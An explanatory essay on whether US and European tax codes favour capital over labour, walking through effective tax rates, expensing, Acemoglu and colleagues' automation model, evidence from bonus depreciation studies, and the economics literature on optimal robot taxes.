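# Tax asymmetry between capital and labour and the robot tax debate

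## Does the tax system treat machines better than workers?

A firm can get work done by paying people (labour) or by using machines, software and buildings (capital), whose owners collect the resulting income. Tax asymmetry is a difference in how heavily the two are taxed. Many economists hold that the United States and most European countries tax labour more heavily, and that this encourages firms to automate work that people could do about as well. The robot tax debate is about how to respond. Proposals include lower taxes on wages, higher taxes on capital in general, and a special levy on machines or software that replace workers, an idea Bill Gates put forward in 2017. Critics answer that the asymmetry is small or nonexistent, so it has to be measured before governments choose a response.

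The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, illustrates the asymmetry with two imaginary ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion of profit. One employs a thousand people. It owes tax on its profit and payroll tax (which funds social insurance) on its wages, while its workers owe income tax and their own share of payroll tax. The other employs nobody, so it may owe the same tax on profit, but there are no wages to tax. Brynjolfsson adds that the US tax code also taxes investors more lightly than workers. The top rates on wages and on capital income were equal in 1986, but by 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term investment gains. Investors also pay nothing on a gain until they sell, and heirs never pay on gains made before they inherit.

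Brynjolfsson's remedy is to treat the two business models equally. He thinks there is a case for going further and favouring wages, for instance through a larger earned income tax credit (a US tax credit for low-paid workers), because widely shared prosperity also benefits people outside the firm. He prefers a broad incentive to having officials sort technologies into those that replace people and those that help them, since most do some of each. A carbon tax similarly leaves firms to find their own ways to pollute less. He still held this view in 2026, when he suggested that fixing the imbalance could do more than a new tax on computing power, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

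The two ventures show why a finance ministry might worry about automation, but they don't quite show that a firm gains by automating. Both make the same profit after wages and payroll tax, so their owners are equally well off, and much of the extra tax from the first venture comes out of the extra income it pays in wages. Any incentive to automate has to appear when a manager chooses between a worker and a machine that would do the same job at the same price before tax.

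### A worker and a machine at the same price

Suppose a company pays a worker $100 in wages and pays the US federal tax on profit, 21 percent. The combined US payroll tax is 15.3 percent for most earners, and the employer pays half of it, 7.65 percent, so the worker costs $107.65. The company deducts the whole amount from its taxable profit in the same year as a business expense, which saves $22.61 in tax and reduces the cost to $85.04.

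A company pays no payroll tax on a machine, and the machine's after-tax cost depends on when the company may deduct the price. Under the traditional rule, called depreciation, the company deducts the price in parts over the years the machine lasts. Under expensing, it deducts the whole price in the year of purchase. Either way the deductions add up to the machine's $100 price, but a later deduction is worth less because the company misses the interest it could have earned on the tax saving. US law has often allowed a mixture, called bonus depreciation, in which the company deducts a large share of the price at once and the rest on the usual schedule. The table assumes a schedule of five equal year-end deductions and an interest rate of 5 percent.

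| Purchase | Cost before profit tax | Value today of tax saved | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 wage plus employer payroll tax | $107.65 | $22.61 | $85.04 |
| $100 machine, expensed | $100.00 | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| $100 machine, half at once, half over five years | $100.00 | $19.59 | $80.41 |
| $100 machine, all over five years | $100.00 | $18.18 | $81.82 |

The worker costs $6.04 more than the expensed machine, and all of that difference is payroll tax. Ending expensing would add $2.82 to the cost of the machine, which closes a little under half the gap. (With a longer schedule or a higher interest rate it would close more.)

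Congress has repeatedly changed how much of a machine's price a company can deduct immediately. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) lists bonus deductions of 30 percent in 2002, 50 percent for 2004 and again from 2008, and 100 percent (full expensing) from September 2010 to the end of 2011 and from 2018 to 2022. Even without a bonus, the ordinary schedules allow larger deductions in the early years. For a machine with a ten-year tax life, bought in the middle of the year, a company can deduct 10, 18 and 14.4 percent of the price in the first three years, compared with 5, 10 and 10 percent if the deductions were spread evenly.

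The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 lets firms immediately deduct the cost of equipment, research and development, and factory buildings, as Adam Michel explains in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Owners of other buildings still wait three to four decades to deduct the full price. Muresianu similarly writes in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, for the Tax Foundation, another think tank, that short-lived assets now get the same tax treatment as wages, while most long-lived ones do not. The expensed row of the table therefore applies to the equipment and software that firms use to automate.

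### What expensing does to the return on a machine

A few dollars on the price of a machine matters more when seen from the investor's side. Suppose a machine costs $100, lasts one year and brings in $105, and that 5 percent is the normal return, just high enough to make the investment worth making. With no tax, the company earns 5 percent. With a 21 percent tax and expensing, which lets the company deduct the full cost immediately, the machine costs the company $79 and the company keeps 79 percent of the $105, or $82.95. The return is still 5 percent, because the government has in effect paid for 21 percent of the machine and taken 21 percent of the proceeds.

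If the company had to wait until the end of the year to deduct the price, it would spend $100, pay tax on $5 of profit and finish with $103.95. Its return would fall to 3.95 percent, so the tax would take 21 percent of the normal return.

Expensing still taxes highly profitable projects. Suppose the machine brings in $120. The government gives up $21 at the start and collects $25.20 a year later, which is worth $24 today. Its net gain is $3, or 21 percent of the $14.29 by which the project's value today exceeds its cost. So at the level of the firm, expensing removes the tax on the normal return and keeps it on any return above that. Garrett Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, considers this the right design because an investor who earns only the normal return has covered costs but is no better off.

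### Measured tax rates

On top of the company's own taxes, workers pay income tax, and shareholders and lenders pay tax on what they receive. Acemoglu and colleagues combine all these taxes into effective tax rates, meaning the share of the value of work, or of the return to an investment, that goes to tax.

The estimate for labour compares what an employee costs with what the employee gets. It includes the full 15.3 percent payroll tax and an income tax of about 10 percent, the average for the bottom 95 percent of earners. It also discounts benefits such as health insurance, because earlier studies suggest that workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents. Together these give an effective tax rate of 25.5 percent. The discount is debatable because nobody collects the missing 35 cents, but it adds only 3 percentage points. A higher estimate of 33.5 percent also includes the public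 support that people lose when they find work, based on a finding that a person out of work costs the public about $4,900 a year, roughly 8 percent of average pay.

For capital they compare what a machine earns each year, after wear and tear, with what investors keep. If the machine earns 5 percent and investors keep 4.5 percent, the effective rate is 10 percent. Nobody can observe the earnings of a machine that was only just worth buying, so the economists calculate them from the firm's break-even condition. When shareholders supply the money, each dollar spent on the machine must yield, every year,

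(r + d) × (1 − a × t) / (1 − t)

where r is the return shareholders demand before their own taxes, d is the share of its value that the machine loses in a year, t is the tax rate on profit, and a is the value today of the deductions that come with a dollar of investment. Expensing sets a to 1. The two tax terms then cancel, and only the shareholders' personal taxes are left. The economists repeat the exercise for equipment, software and buildings, for corporations and for businesses such as partnerships that pay no corporate tax, and for shares and debt, and then average the results.

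They find that the effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. The rate on labour stayed near 25.5 percent. More generous deductions explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s. Acemoglu told MIT News that lower taxes on investors, and a shift by many businesses into legal forms that avoid the corporate tax, also contributed. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives 25.5 and 5 percent as today's rates, but these are the same estimates from 2020. The 5 percent may still be about right, since the 2025 act again allows immediate deductions for equipment.

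Borrowing can push the effective tax rate below zero, because companies also deduct interest. If the company buying the one-year machine borrows the $79 at 5 percent, it owes $3.95 of interest, and deducting that interest saves it 83 cents of tax. It then breaks even if the machine brings in $103.95, so a machine that earns 3.95 percent can pay a lender 5 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that lenders to corporations pay an average tax of 16.84 percent on their interest, so they keep about 4.16 percent, which is more than the machine earned. The effective tax rate is about minus 5 percent. In general, when a corporation borrows to buy a machine it can expense, the rate is roughly the lender's tax rate minus the corporation's. Debt has only a small effect on the overall result, though. If firms had used only shareholders' money, the rate for the 2010s would have been 12 percent instead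 of 10.

The European Union also taxes labour at a higher rate than capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) put the EU-wide rates for 2023 at 37.0 percent on labour and 19.6 percent on capital. The difference ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. According to the European Commission (2026), taxes on labour provided 51.5 percent of EU tax revenue in 2024, while taxes on capital provided 21.6 percent.

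The European and American rates are not directly comparable. Bastani and colleagues divide the tax collected by the income it falls on, which gives an average rate across all investments, profitable or not. They count the earnings of the self-employed as capital income, although much of this is pay for work, and they do not deduct depreciation. They also include property and wealth taxes in capital taxes. The US figures, by contrast, are for a new machine that only just breaks even.

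The same distinction accounts for much of the disagreement over the American numbers. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* gives top federal rates of about 40 percent for both labour and capital, with average rates close to half that. Michel gets the figure for capital by combining the 21 percent corporate tax with the tax of up to 23.8 percent that shareholders pay on what is left. He also cites the economist Kyle Pomerleau, who finds average rates on investment from the mid-20s to the mid-30s. Watson cites work by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that puts labour taxes only slightly above capital taxes in 2018. Averages like these include the tax on large profits, which expensing leaves in place, so they are the better guide to how much owners pay. The rate on the break-even machine is what matters for whether a firm buys one more, and Watson agrees with the other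 side about the facts there. He says that expensing brings the rate on break-even investments to zero, which he thinks is a good thing.

### Disputes over the comparison

Michel objects to calling expensing a subsidy. Companies already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, and expensing treats machines the same way. He is right about the tax on profit, since the table shows that the worker and the expensed machine both cost 79 cents per dollar spent. But this comparison leaves out the payroll tax, which Michel concedes is the one significant asymmetry in the firm's choice. It also leaves out the taxes that workers and investors go on to pay, which the effective rates include.

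The payroll tax may not make workers more expensive to employ, however. Michel says economists generally assume that it falls overwhelmingly on workers, through lower pay. If so, the gap in the table closes. If the wage drops to $92.89, the employer's tax is $7.11 and the worker costs $100 before profit tax and $79 after it, so the manager has no tax reason to prefer the machine. Likewise, workers' own payroll and income taxes affect the employer only to the extent that they raise the pay workers demand.

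Michel cites no study for the claim, and it is probably too strong as a general rule. Workers bear the whole tax only if the amount of work they offer does not respond to pay. Acemoglu and colleagues read the evidence as showing that it does respond, with hours rising about 0.7 percent when the share of pay that workers keep rises by 1 percent. Wages also cannot fall below the legal minimum, so the employer has to absorb the payroll tax for a worker already at that level. Olivier Blanchard, in the discussion printed with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, asked whether their model allowed for low-skilled workers whom the minimum wage makes unemployable. Workers bear some of the tax on capital too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar, which finds that workers bear 35 percent of state corporate taxes. Anyone who lowers the labour tax rate to account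 for who ends up paying should therefore lower the capital rate too. The $6.04 is best read as an upper limit on what the payroll tax adds to the firm's cost, and the true figure likely differs between a cashier on the minimum wage and a well-paid accountant.

Acemoglu and colleagues base their corporate tax rate on revenue actually collected. Bonus depreciation moves deductions forward without changing their total, so it lowers tax revenue in the year of the purchase and raises it later. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on their paper at its presentation, worried that their rate included the initial fall in revenue but not the later rise. Michel goes further and attributes most of their low estimate of the tax rate on capital to this error.

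The worry is reasonable, but it gives little reason to doubt the 5 percent estimate. The published calculation subtracts depreciation allowances from profits before dividing, which should reduce the problem. More importantly, with full expensing the corporate tax rate drops out of the formula for a machine financed by shareholders, and a higher rate increases the subsidy for one financed by lenders. Correcting an understated corporate rate would therefore leave the 5 percent estimate unchanged or lower it. The estimates for years with slower deductions are more sensitive to this problem. Zwick himself considered it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital has fallen.

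His second point seems stronger. When interest rates are low, getting a deduction early is worth little, so bonus depreciation should not change firms' behaviour very much. The effective rate can still swing widely, because the normal return is itself so small. In the one-year example, waiting a year for the deduction costs the company $1 on a $100 machine, and that dollar is the whole difference between an effective rate of zero and one of 21 percent. The 25.5 percent rate on labour is a share of everything the employer spends on the worker, while the 5 percent rate on capital is a share of the thin margin left after wear and tear. On the economists' own inputs (investors who want about 4 percent after tax, equipment that loses about 15 percent of its value a year), raising the rate on equipment from 5 to 25.5 percent would make the equipment only about 6 percent more expensive to use. The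 gap does favour machines, but much less than "five times the tax" would suggest.

Daniel J. Hemel, a law professor at New York University, disputes that there is a neutral baseline for this comparison. *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (Hemel, 2020) argues that the US code favours capital only if one assumes that the country ought to tax income. A pure income tax treats a dollar of interest the same as a dollar of wages, so exempting the normal return favours capital. Under a pure consumption tax, people pay when they spend, and it shouldn't matter whether they spend now or later. Suppose a worker earns $100 and pays 20 percent in tax. The worker can spend $80 today, or save it at 5 percent and spend $84 next year. Taxing the interest at the same rate cuts next year's sum to $83.20, which penalises the worker for waiting. By this standard, any tax on the normal return is too much, and the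 US code, which still collects some, is biased against capital.

Hemel also doubts that robots are simply capital. A robot's price includes the pay of the engineers who built it, and those engineers often face higher tax rates than the workers the robot could displace. The price of the $100 machine in the table therefore includes some labour tax, which narrows the gap by an amount that nobody in this debate has measured.

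Hemel is right that an appeal to equal treatment, such as Brynjolfsson's, needs a standard for what counts as equal. Choosing between income and consumption as that standard is partly a question of fairness, which effective tax rates can't settle. Acemoglu and colleagues try to avoid the choice. They ask which pair of tax rates on capital and labour would raise the revenue the government needs with the least loss of welfare, given how strongly work and saving respond to tax, and they judge the actual rates against that pair.

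## Does the tax gap cause too much automation?

Taxes have little influence on automation where a machine is far better or far worse than a person. They matter for work that a person and a machine can do at nearly the same cost, and Acemoglu and colleagues built their model around that kind of work.

### How firms decide what to automate

In the model, production consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The economists order the tasks by how good people are at them relative to machines. In a supermarket, adding up prices might come near the start of the list and calming an angry customer near the end. Firms choose the cheaper option for each task, so machines do everything up to the point where a worker and a machine cost the same, and people do everything after it.

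Automating the last task before that point therefore saves a firm almost nothing, but it still displaces the people who did the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Brown gives the self-checkout kiosk as an example in the MIT Sloan article *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*.

Such automation can hurt the economy even when it saves the firm a little money. Suppose a worker costs the firm $100. At the effective US tax rate on labour of 25.5 percent, the worker gets $74.50. Many people would also do their job for less than it pays, because bargaining or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated holds wages up. The economists call this gap the labour-market wedge and set it at 15 percent, so the worker would have done the job for about $63. If the firm buys a machine that does the same work for $99, it saves $1. But if the worker stays out of work, the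 economy has spent $99 to free up time that the worker valued at $63, a loss of about $36. (This ignores the small amount of tax in the machine's cost.) The government loses $25.50 in revenue, the worker loses about $11, and the firm gains $1.

Some displaced workers move to other tasks, so the loss applies only to work that disappears altogether. But the firm's saving is too small to make up for even a modest loss of work. The economists conclude that if taxes favour capital and employment is already too low, people would be better off with slightly less automation than firms choose. Reducing automation costs very little at first, because the first tasks returned to people are those where machines saved least. The cost grows as people take back tasks where machines save more, so the argument supports only a limited reduction.

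### The best taxes on capital and labour

A tax does more damage when people respond to it strongly by working or saving less. A government that needs a given amount of revenue should therefore tax the less responsive of the two, capital or labour, more heavily. It should also go easier on labour than this rule alone suggests, because the wedge already holds employment down. In the model, the best tax rate t on either one satisfies

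t / (1 − t) = m / e − (1 − m) × w

where e is the supply elasticity (the percentage change in the amount supplied when the share of income kept after tax rises by 1 percent), w is the wedge, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the government's need for revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.65 for capital, with no wedge, and 0.7 for labour, with a wedge of 0.15. Matching the revenue of the 2010s takes an m of about 0.24. The right-hand side is then 0.363 for capital and 0.223 for labour, which gives tax rates of 26.65 and 18.22 percent. The actual rates were about 10 and 25.5 percent.

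The two elasticities are so close that without the wedge the formula would give nearly equal rates. The US system would still favour capital by that standard, so the wedge affects the size of the bias but not its direction. Estimates of how much people's earnings fall in the long run after they lose a job range from 5 to 25 percent, and the 15 percent figure is the middle of that range. The economists admit that part of this loss may reflect skills useful only to the old employer. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labour economist who commented on the paper, adds that American workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades. This would have shrunk the wedge and could have offset the effect of falling capital taxes on automation.

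The table shows the model's predictions for several policies, compared with the taxes of the 2010s. Welfare is the percentage rise in consumption that people would value as much as the policy change.

| Policy | Tax on capital | Tax on labour | Automation tax | Employment | Net output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes of the 2010s | 10% | 25.5% | none | – | – | – |
| Best taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | none | +4.02% | +0.44% | +0.38% |
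| Automation tax only | 10% | 25.5% | 10.15% | +1.14% | −0.10% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax and new capital tax | 8.39% | 25.5% | 12.90% | +1.59% | +0.16% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax and new labour tax | 10% | 24.89% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.20% | +0.18% |

Under the best taxes, employment rises by 4 percent, about ten times as much as welfare. Welfare rises less because people give up free time to work more, and because the higher tax on capital discourages investment. The published figures imply that the economy would have about 7 percent less capital, which is why the extra work adds so little to output. Readers who value employment for its own sake, or for its effects on families and towns, will find these results more impressive than readers who consider only welfare as the model measures it.

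The economists also simulated the capital tax cuts that Congress made between 2000 and the mid-2010s. In the model, these cuts raised employment by 1.01 percent and lost $162,851 in revenue per job added. A cut in labour taxes that lost the same revenue would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at $45,954 per job. The capital tax cuts raised employment less partly because they encouraged firms to automate more tasks.

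### Why the automation tax is not a robot tax

Cheaper machines can help workers when the machines do tasks that people do comparatively badly. A cheaper welding robot lowers the cost of a car, and a carmaker that sells more cars needs more people for the rest of the work. The automation tax in the model therefore applies only to machines that take over tasks where people still have a comparative advantage, while a general robot tax would also fall on the welding robot. The model's tax is 10.15 percent, so a firm automates such a task only if the machine cuts the cost of the task by more than that.

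If the government cannot lower labour taxes, the best policy in the model combines an automation tax with a lower tax on capital in general (fourth row of the table). Firms then use more machines in the tasks that machines do well and fewer in the tasks where they barely save money.

A government that sets capital and labour taxes at their best rates needs no automation tax. The prices of workers and machines then reflect their value to society, so firms that minimise their costs automate the right amount. Acemoglu and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, if researchers have already put too much effort into automation, the government may also need to steer research towards technology that creates new tasks for people.

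Both commentators doubted that tax officials could tell which machines to tax. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of the automation tax needed more thought. He said that reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes would help even without an automation tax.

### How strongly savers respond

Much of the discussion at the paper's presentation was about its elasticity of 0.65 for capital. If people save much less when returns fall, a higher tax on capital leaves workers with fewer machines and lower wages, so the best tax is low. Eric Zwick thought most economists believed that capital responds more strongly than labour, and pointed to estimates between 6 and 14 by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro. Robert Hall argued that wealthy people supply most capital, so the saving of a typical household matters little, and that an elasticity below 1 was extremely low. Katz worried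 that capital can move abroad, and that labour might respond less than the paper assumed.

Acemoglu replied that a single firm may find capital easy to obtain, but the supply to the whole economy depends on how much people save. He said the best studies put the elasticity of that supply at around 0.7, though the evidence is noisy. Restrepo added that the results hold at higher values.

Under the formula, the actual tax rates of the 2010s would have been optimal if the elasticity of capital had been about 2.8 instead of 0.65. The 5 percent rate on equipment and software after 2017 would be optimal at an elasticity of about 5.9. The Danish study behind the choice of 0.65 implies a long-run elasticity of 1.15 for very wealthy people if investments return 5 percent after tax, and 1.9 if they return 7 percent. So Hall's point about the wealthy weakens the case for higher capital taxes without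 reversing it. House and Shapiro's estimates would reverse it, but they are a poor guide to a permanent change because they come from a temporary tax break, which gives firms a reason to rush their purchases.

*Inelastic Capital* (Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant, 2026) also suggests that higher returns increase the supply of capital only to a limited extent. Making equipment and buildings takes a lot of labour, much of it specialised, so higher demand for capital partly raises its price. In the paper's simulations, a permanent 1 percent rise in the share of capital income that owners keep increases the amount of capital by 0.73 percent after ten years and 1.51 percent in the long run, compared with 1.53 and 1.94 percent in the standard model. These numbers reflect the behaviour of firms as well as savers, so they do not belong in the formula, but they support Acemoglu's view that infinite elasticity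 is an unrealistic benchmark.

Zwick also objected that the model has a wedge for labour but none for capital, although many firms struggle to raise money for good projects. When Acemoglu and colleagues added a 15 percent wedge for capital, the gains from moving to the best taxes fell by about half.

Katz also noted that the model leaves out foreign competition. He cited a French study by Philippe Aghion and coauthors, which finds that automation raised employment in industries exposed to international competition but not in others. A firm that passes up a small saving from automation may lose customers to a foreign rival that automates, and the workers the policy was meant to protect may then lose their jobs anyway.

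### When technology sets the limit

The argument for discouraging automation relies on firms having already automated every task where machines save much money. Acemoglu and colleagues note in a footnote that firms may instead want to automate more tasks but lack the technology. In that case, the last task they automated still saves them a substantial amount, and if the saving is large enough, the argument fails.

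This exception could matter a lot for AI. Suppose a new AI model can do a task for $20 that costs $100 when a person does it. The firm would automate the task under any plausible tax code, even with a 10.15 percent automation tax. By the economic model's standard, it should, because even if the worker never finds another job, the economy spends $20 to free up time that the worker valued at $63. The worker is still worse off, which is a reason to compensate them, but preserving the job would be an expensive way to do so.

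When AI improves quickly, each new generation can do more tasks, and firms may automate many of them at a large saving. The tax gap explains little of that automation. It could still change the decision where an AI system needs costly checking or has to fit into old software, since the saving there may be small. The 2020 argument applies better if more AI adoption is of this second kind. It would also apply better if progress slowed, because firms would run out of the most profitable tasks to automate and move on to those that save little.

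### What tax breaks for machines did to jobs

Olivier Blanchard was disappointed that the paper offered so little direct evidence that relative taxes affect automation. The closest American evidence comes from studies of bonus depreciation, which lets firms deduct equipment costs early. The model predicts that capital tax cuts raise employment a little, so finding that bonus depreciation created jobs does not refute it. It is more informative to look at how many jobs the policy created relative to its cost, and whether firms replaced some kinds of workers.

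Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied more than 120,000 firms and found that bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment relative to other investment. The increase was 10.4 percent from the rule's introduction through 2004 and 16.9 percent from 2008 to 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as big ones. Firms that bought more equipment because of the rule also paid more in total wages, but total wages can rise without any new jobs.

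Bonus depreciation is worth most for equipment that firms would otherwise have to deduct slowly, so some industries, and the counties where they are concentrated, gain more from it than others. In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019) compared employment in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to the rule with employment in one at the 25th. Employment had moved in parallel before 2002, but over the following decade it was on average 2.1 percent higher in the more exposed county.

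However, more exposed counties added no further jobs after 2005, even though firms responded to the rule with even more investment after 2008. Earnings per worker fell slightly. In industries with many jobs that were prone to automation, employment rose more at first and then fell back faster after 2006. This pattern is consistent with firms first buying machines that needed operators and later machines that replaced them, but the data do not show what the machines did.

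Garrett and colleagues estimate that the rule cost $20,000 to $50,000 per job, far below the $162,851 that the 2020 model gives for capital tax cuts. If they are right, tax breaks for machines create jobs about as cheaply as the labour tax cut in the model. But they get this figure by scaling up differences between counties to a national total of 6.24 million jobs, or 5.7 percent of employment in 2001. That is a large gain from a rule that lowered the cost of investment by only about 2.25 percent. Some counties may also have gained jobs that others lost, and Garrett and colleagues warn that their method cannot show whether national employment rose or fell.

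A later study, *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021), compared the third of US manufacturing plants that benefited most from bonus depreciation with the rest, from 1997 to 2011. The first group raised their investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others, and by 2011 their employment was 9.5 percent higher. Employment of production workers, whom one would expect machines to replace, rose by 11.5 percent. Cheaper equipment lowered costs, so the plants made and sold more, and the economists attribute 90 percent of the increase in production jobs to this growth. The effect on jobs was larger in industries that were more likely to adopt robots.

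These results challenge an important input to the 2020 model. Acemoglu and colleagues assume, from earlier estimates, that cheaper capital eventually lowers workers' share of income because firms use it to replace them, but Curtis and colleagues find that machines and production workers complement each other. In another version of their county study, however, Garrett and colleagues find that firms substitute capital for labour more easily over time. Factories are also only part of the economy, and a plant that grows because its costs have fallen may take business from competitors that employ more people.

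Machines can also replace some workers without reducing total employment. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, found that when states expanded a tax break for equipment, eligible firms hired more skilled workers immediately and cut routine jobs within about two years, with no significant effect on total employment. This is the clearest American evidence that investment incentives can displace particular workers. However, the study covers Section 179, which lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment at once, so its findings may not carry over to bonus depreciation at large firms.

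Other recent studies have not found such a shift. In *Integrators*, Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) summarise newer research on individual firms as showing that firms that invest add jobs without changing their mix of skills. They suspect that firms often do not hire the people whose skills new machines most require. If so, studies that cover only the investing firms will miss part of the effect on jobs.

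None of the bonus depreciation studies separates automation from other investment. The rule covers restaurant ovens and delivery vans as well as robots, and the comparisons by automation risk or robot use are between industries, not types of machine. More direct evidence comes from South Korea, which in 2018 cut tax credits specifically for automation. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, finds that investment in automation fell sharply in industries with many affected firms. The credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, according to *Industries impacted by quasi robot tax South Korea reduced industrial robot installations* (2026), a summary by ITIF, a US technology think tank. This raised the price of a robot by about 4 percent, somewhat less than the roughly 6 percent increase needed to tax American equipment at the same rate as labour. So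 a tax gap as large as the American one can plausibly change how much firms automate. But fewer robots do not necessarily mean more jobs, since a firm that cancels a robot may also produce less or move the work abroad.

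## Is taxing robots a good way to help workers?

A robot tax could have three aims: to slow the loss of jobs, to narrow the gap between high and low earners, or to replace the tax that displaced workers used to pay. One tax is unlikely to do all three. If it deters firms from buying robots, it raises little money. It could also save jobs without reducing inequality, because the workers it protects may not be the poorest.

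### The case against taxing what firms use

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn or spend but not the inputs firms use. Economists call this result production efficiency. Like taxes on earnings and spending, a tax on inputs discourages work, because it leads to higher prices or lower wages. It also makes production wasteful.

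Suppose a job costs $105 with people, which is what their time is really worth, and $95 with a robot. A 15 percent tax raises the robot's price to $109.25, so the firm keeps the workers and the economy uses $105 of resources instead of $95. The tax raises no money because the firm doesn't buy the robot. Without the tax, the economy would be $10 richer, and the government could tax part of that gain to compensate anyone who lost out. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar argument in the Financial Times in 2017. If fifty people can build robots that do the work of a hundred, he would rather have the extra output and protect the displaced workers through taxes and transfers.

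The theorem assumes competitive markets, prices that reflect all costs and benefits, and no untaxed pure profits. Acemoglu and colleagues base their automation tax on a violation of the assumption about prices, since wages in their model exceed what workers' time is worth. The theorem also assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of work. It would have to tax a machinist and a designer differently even when they earn the same salary, which real income taxes do not do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, argue for a temporary robot tax because income taxes do not make this distinction.

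### Using a robot tax to narrow wages

In one model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers, who earn less, but it sees only people's incomes, not their occupations or hours. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and works 40 hours for $800 a week, while a non-routine worker earns $50 an hour. If the government gives generous support to anyone who earns $800, the non-routine worker can qualify by working only 16 hours, which limits how generous the support can be.

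A robot tax raises demand for routine workers and lowers it for non-routine workers. If their hourly wages move to $21 and $48, a non-routine worker needs 17.5 hours to match a routine worker's pay for a 40-hour week. Non-routine workers are then less tempted to cut their hours to qualify for support, so the government can offer a little more of it. The best tax balances this benefit against the loss from using too few robots. If the two kinds of worker were perfect substitutes, a robot tax could not change their relative wages, and production efficiency would hold again.

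The 2020 draft of *Should Robots Be Taxed?* puts the best tax rate on robots at 5.1 percent for the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent for the next, 0.6 percent for the one after, and zero from then on. It estimates that the US tax system already taxed robots at 1.8 percent after the 2017 reform, so the best rate would fall below the existing one in the third decade.

The tax disappears because people in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can never switch. Helping older routine workers does not affect the choice they have already made, but promising the same help to future routine workers would discourage young people from training for other jobs. The tax therefore ends when the older generation retires, although every later government would be tempted to bring it back. This assumes that young people can tell which jobs will not be automated. If AI keeps automating occupations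 that looked safe, each decade will have new workers stuck in jobs that machines can do, and the case for a tax could last much longer.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) relies on the same mechanism but needs fewer assumptions about how firms use robots. In its formula, the best tax depends mainly on how robots change wages at each income level, which economists can measure. With Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for American industrial robots, the 2022 draft gives a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports a range of 1 to 3.7 percent for the published version. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

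Chinese imports have affected American wages about as much as robots have, but the draft's formula gives a tariff on them of at most 0.12 percent. Imports are a much larger part of the economy than robots, so each dollar of imports changes wages less. The right tax rate for AI would similarly depend on how much each dollar of AI spending changes relative wages, which can't be measured from data on factory robots. The published version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) finds that the best tax can shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. Costinot told Dizikes that each additional robot may matter less for inequality once there are many.

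*Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023) finds that the optimal policy is to subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. The 2018 draft instead had a small tax that faded as robots got cheaper. Whether to tax or subsidise robots is hard to determine partly because many routine jobs pay middling wages. A robot tax then narrows the wage gap between routine workers and professionals but widens the gap between routine workers and cleaners and other low-paid manual workers.

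The size of the benefit is less uncertain, and it appears to be small. Thuemmel finds that a government can get most of the available gain by adjusting the income tax, and that taxing robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. Costinot and Werning also describe the gains as minimal, even where income taxes are far from ideal. So the wage argument justifies a robot tax in theory, but a government that can reform its income tax would gain little from one.

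Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero. They look only at the economy after it has fully adjusted to better automation, so they leave out the decades in which Guerreiro and colleagues consider a tax worthwhile. Their advice on other taxes is not robust, since they favour a lower consumption tax in the April 2026 version, but in the July 2026 version the largest gain comes from a higher one.

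AI may change which workers need help. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. In the paper's model, this narrows the wage gap at first, so the government should subsidise AI. Once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise traditional machines.

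That description of the turning point is less precise than the model, because nobody in the model can change occupation. In the model, the turning point comes when the government has to stop manual workers from claiming the treatment it intends for cognitive workers, which roughly means that cognitive workers have become the group in need. The economists give no tax rate. Their result also depends on AI continuing to hurt cognitive pay more than manual pay, and better robots could change that.

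### Layoffs and lost customers

The wage argument is about sharing the gains from automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits. Workers are also customers, so a firm's layoffs reduce sales, mostly at other firms.

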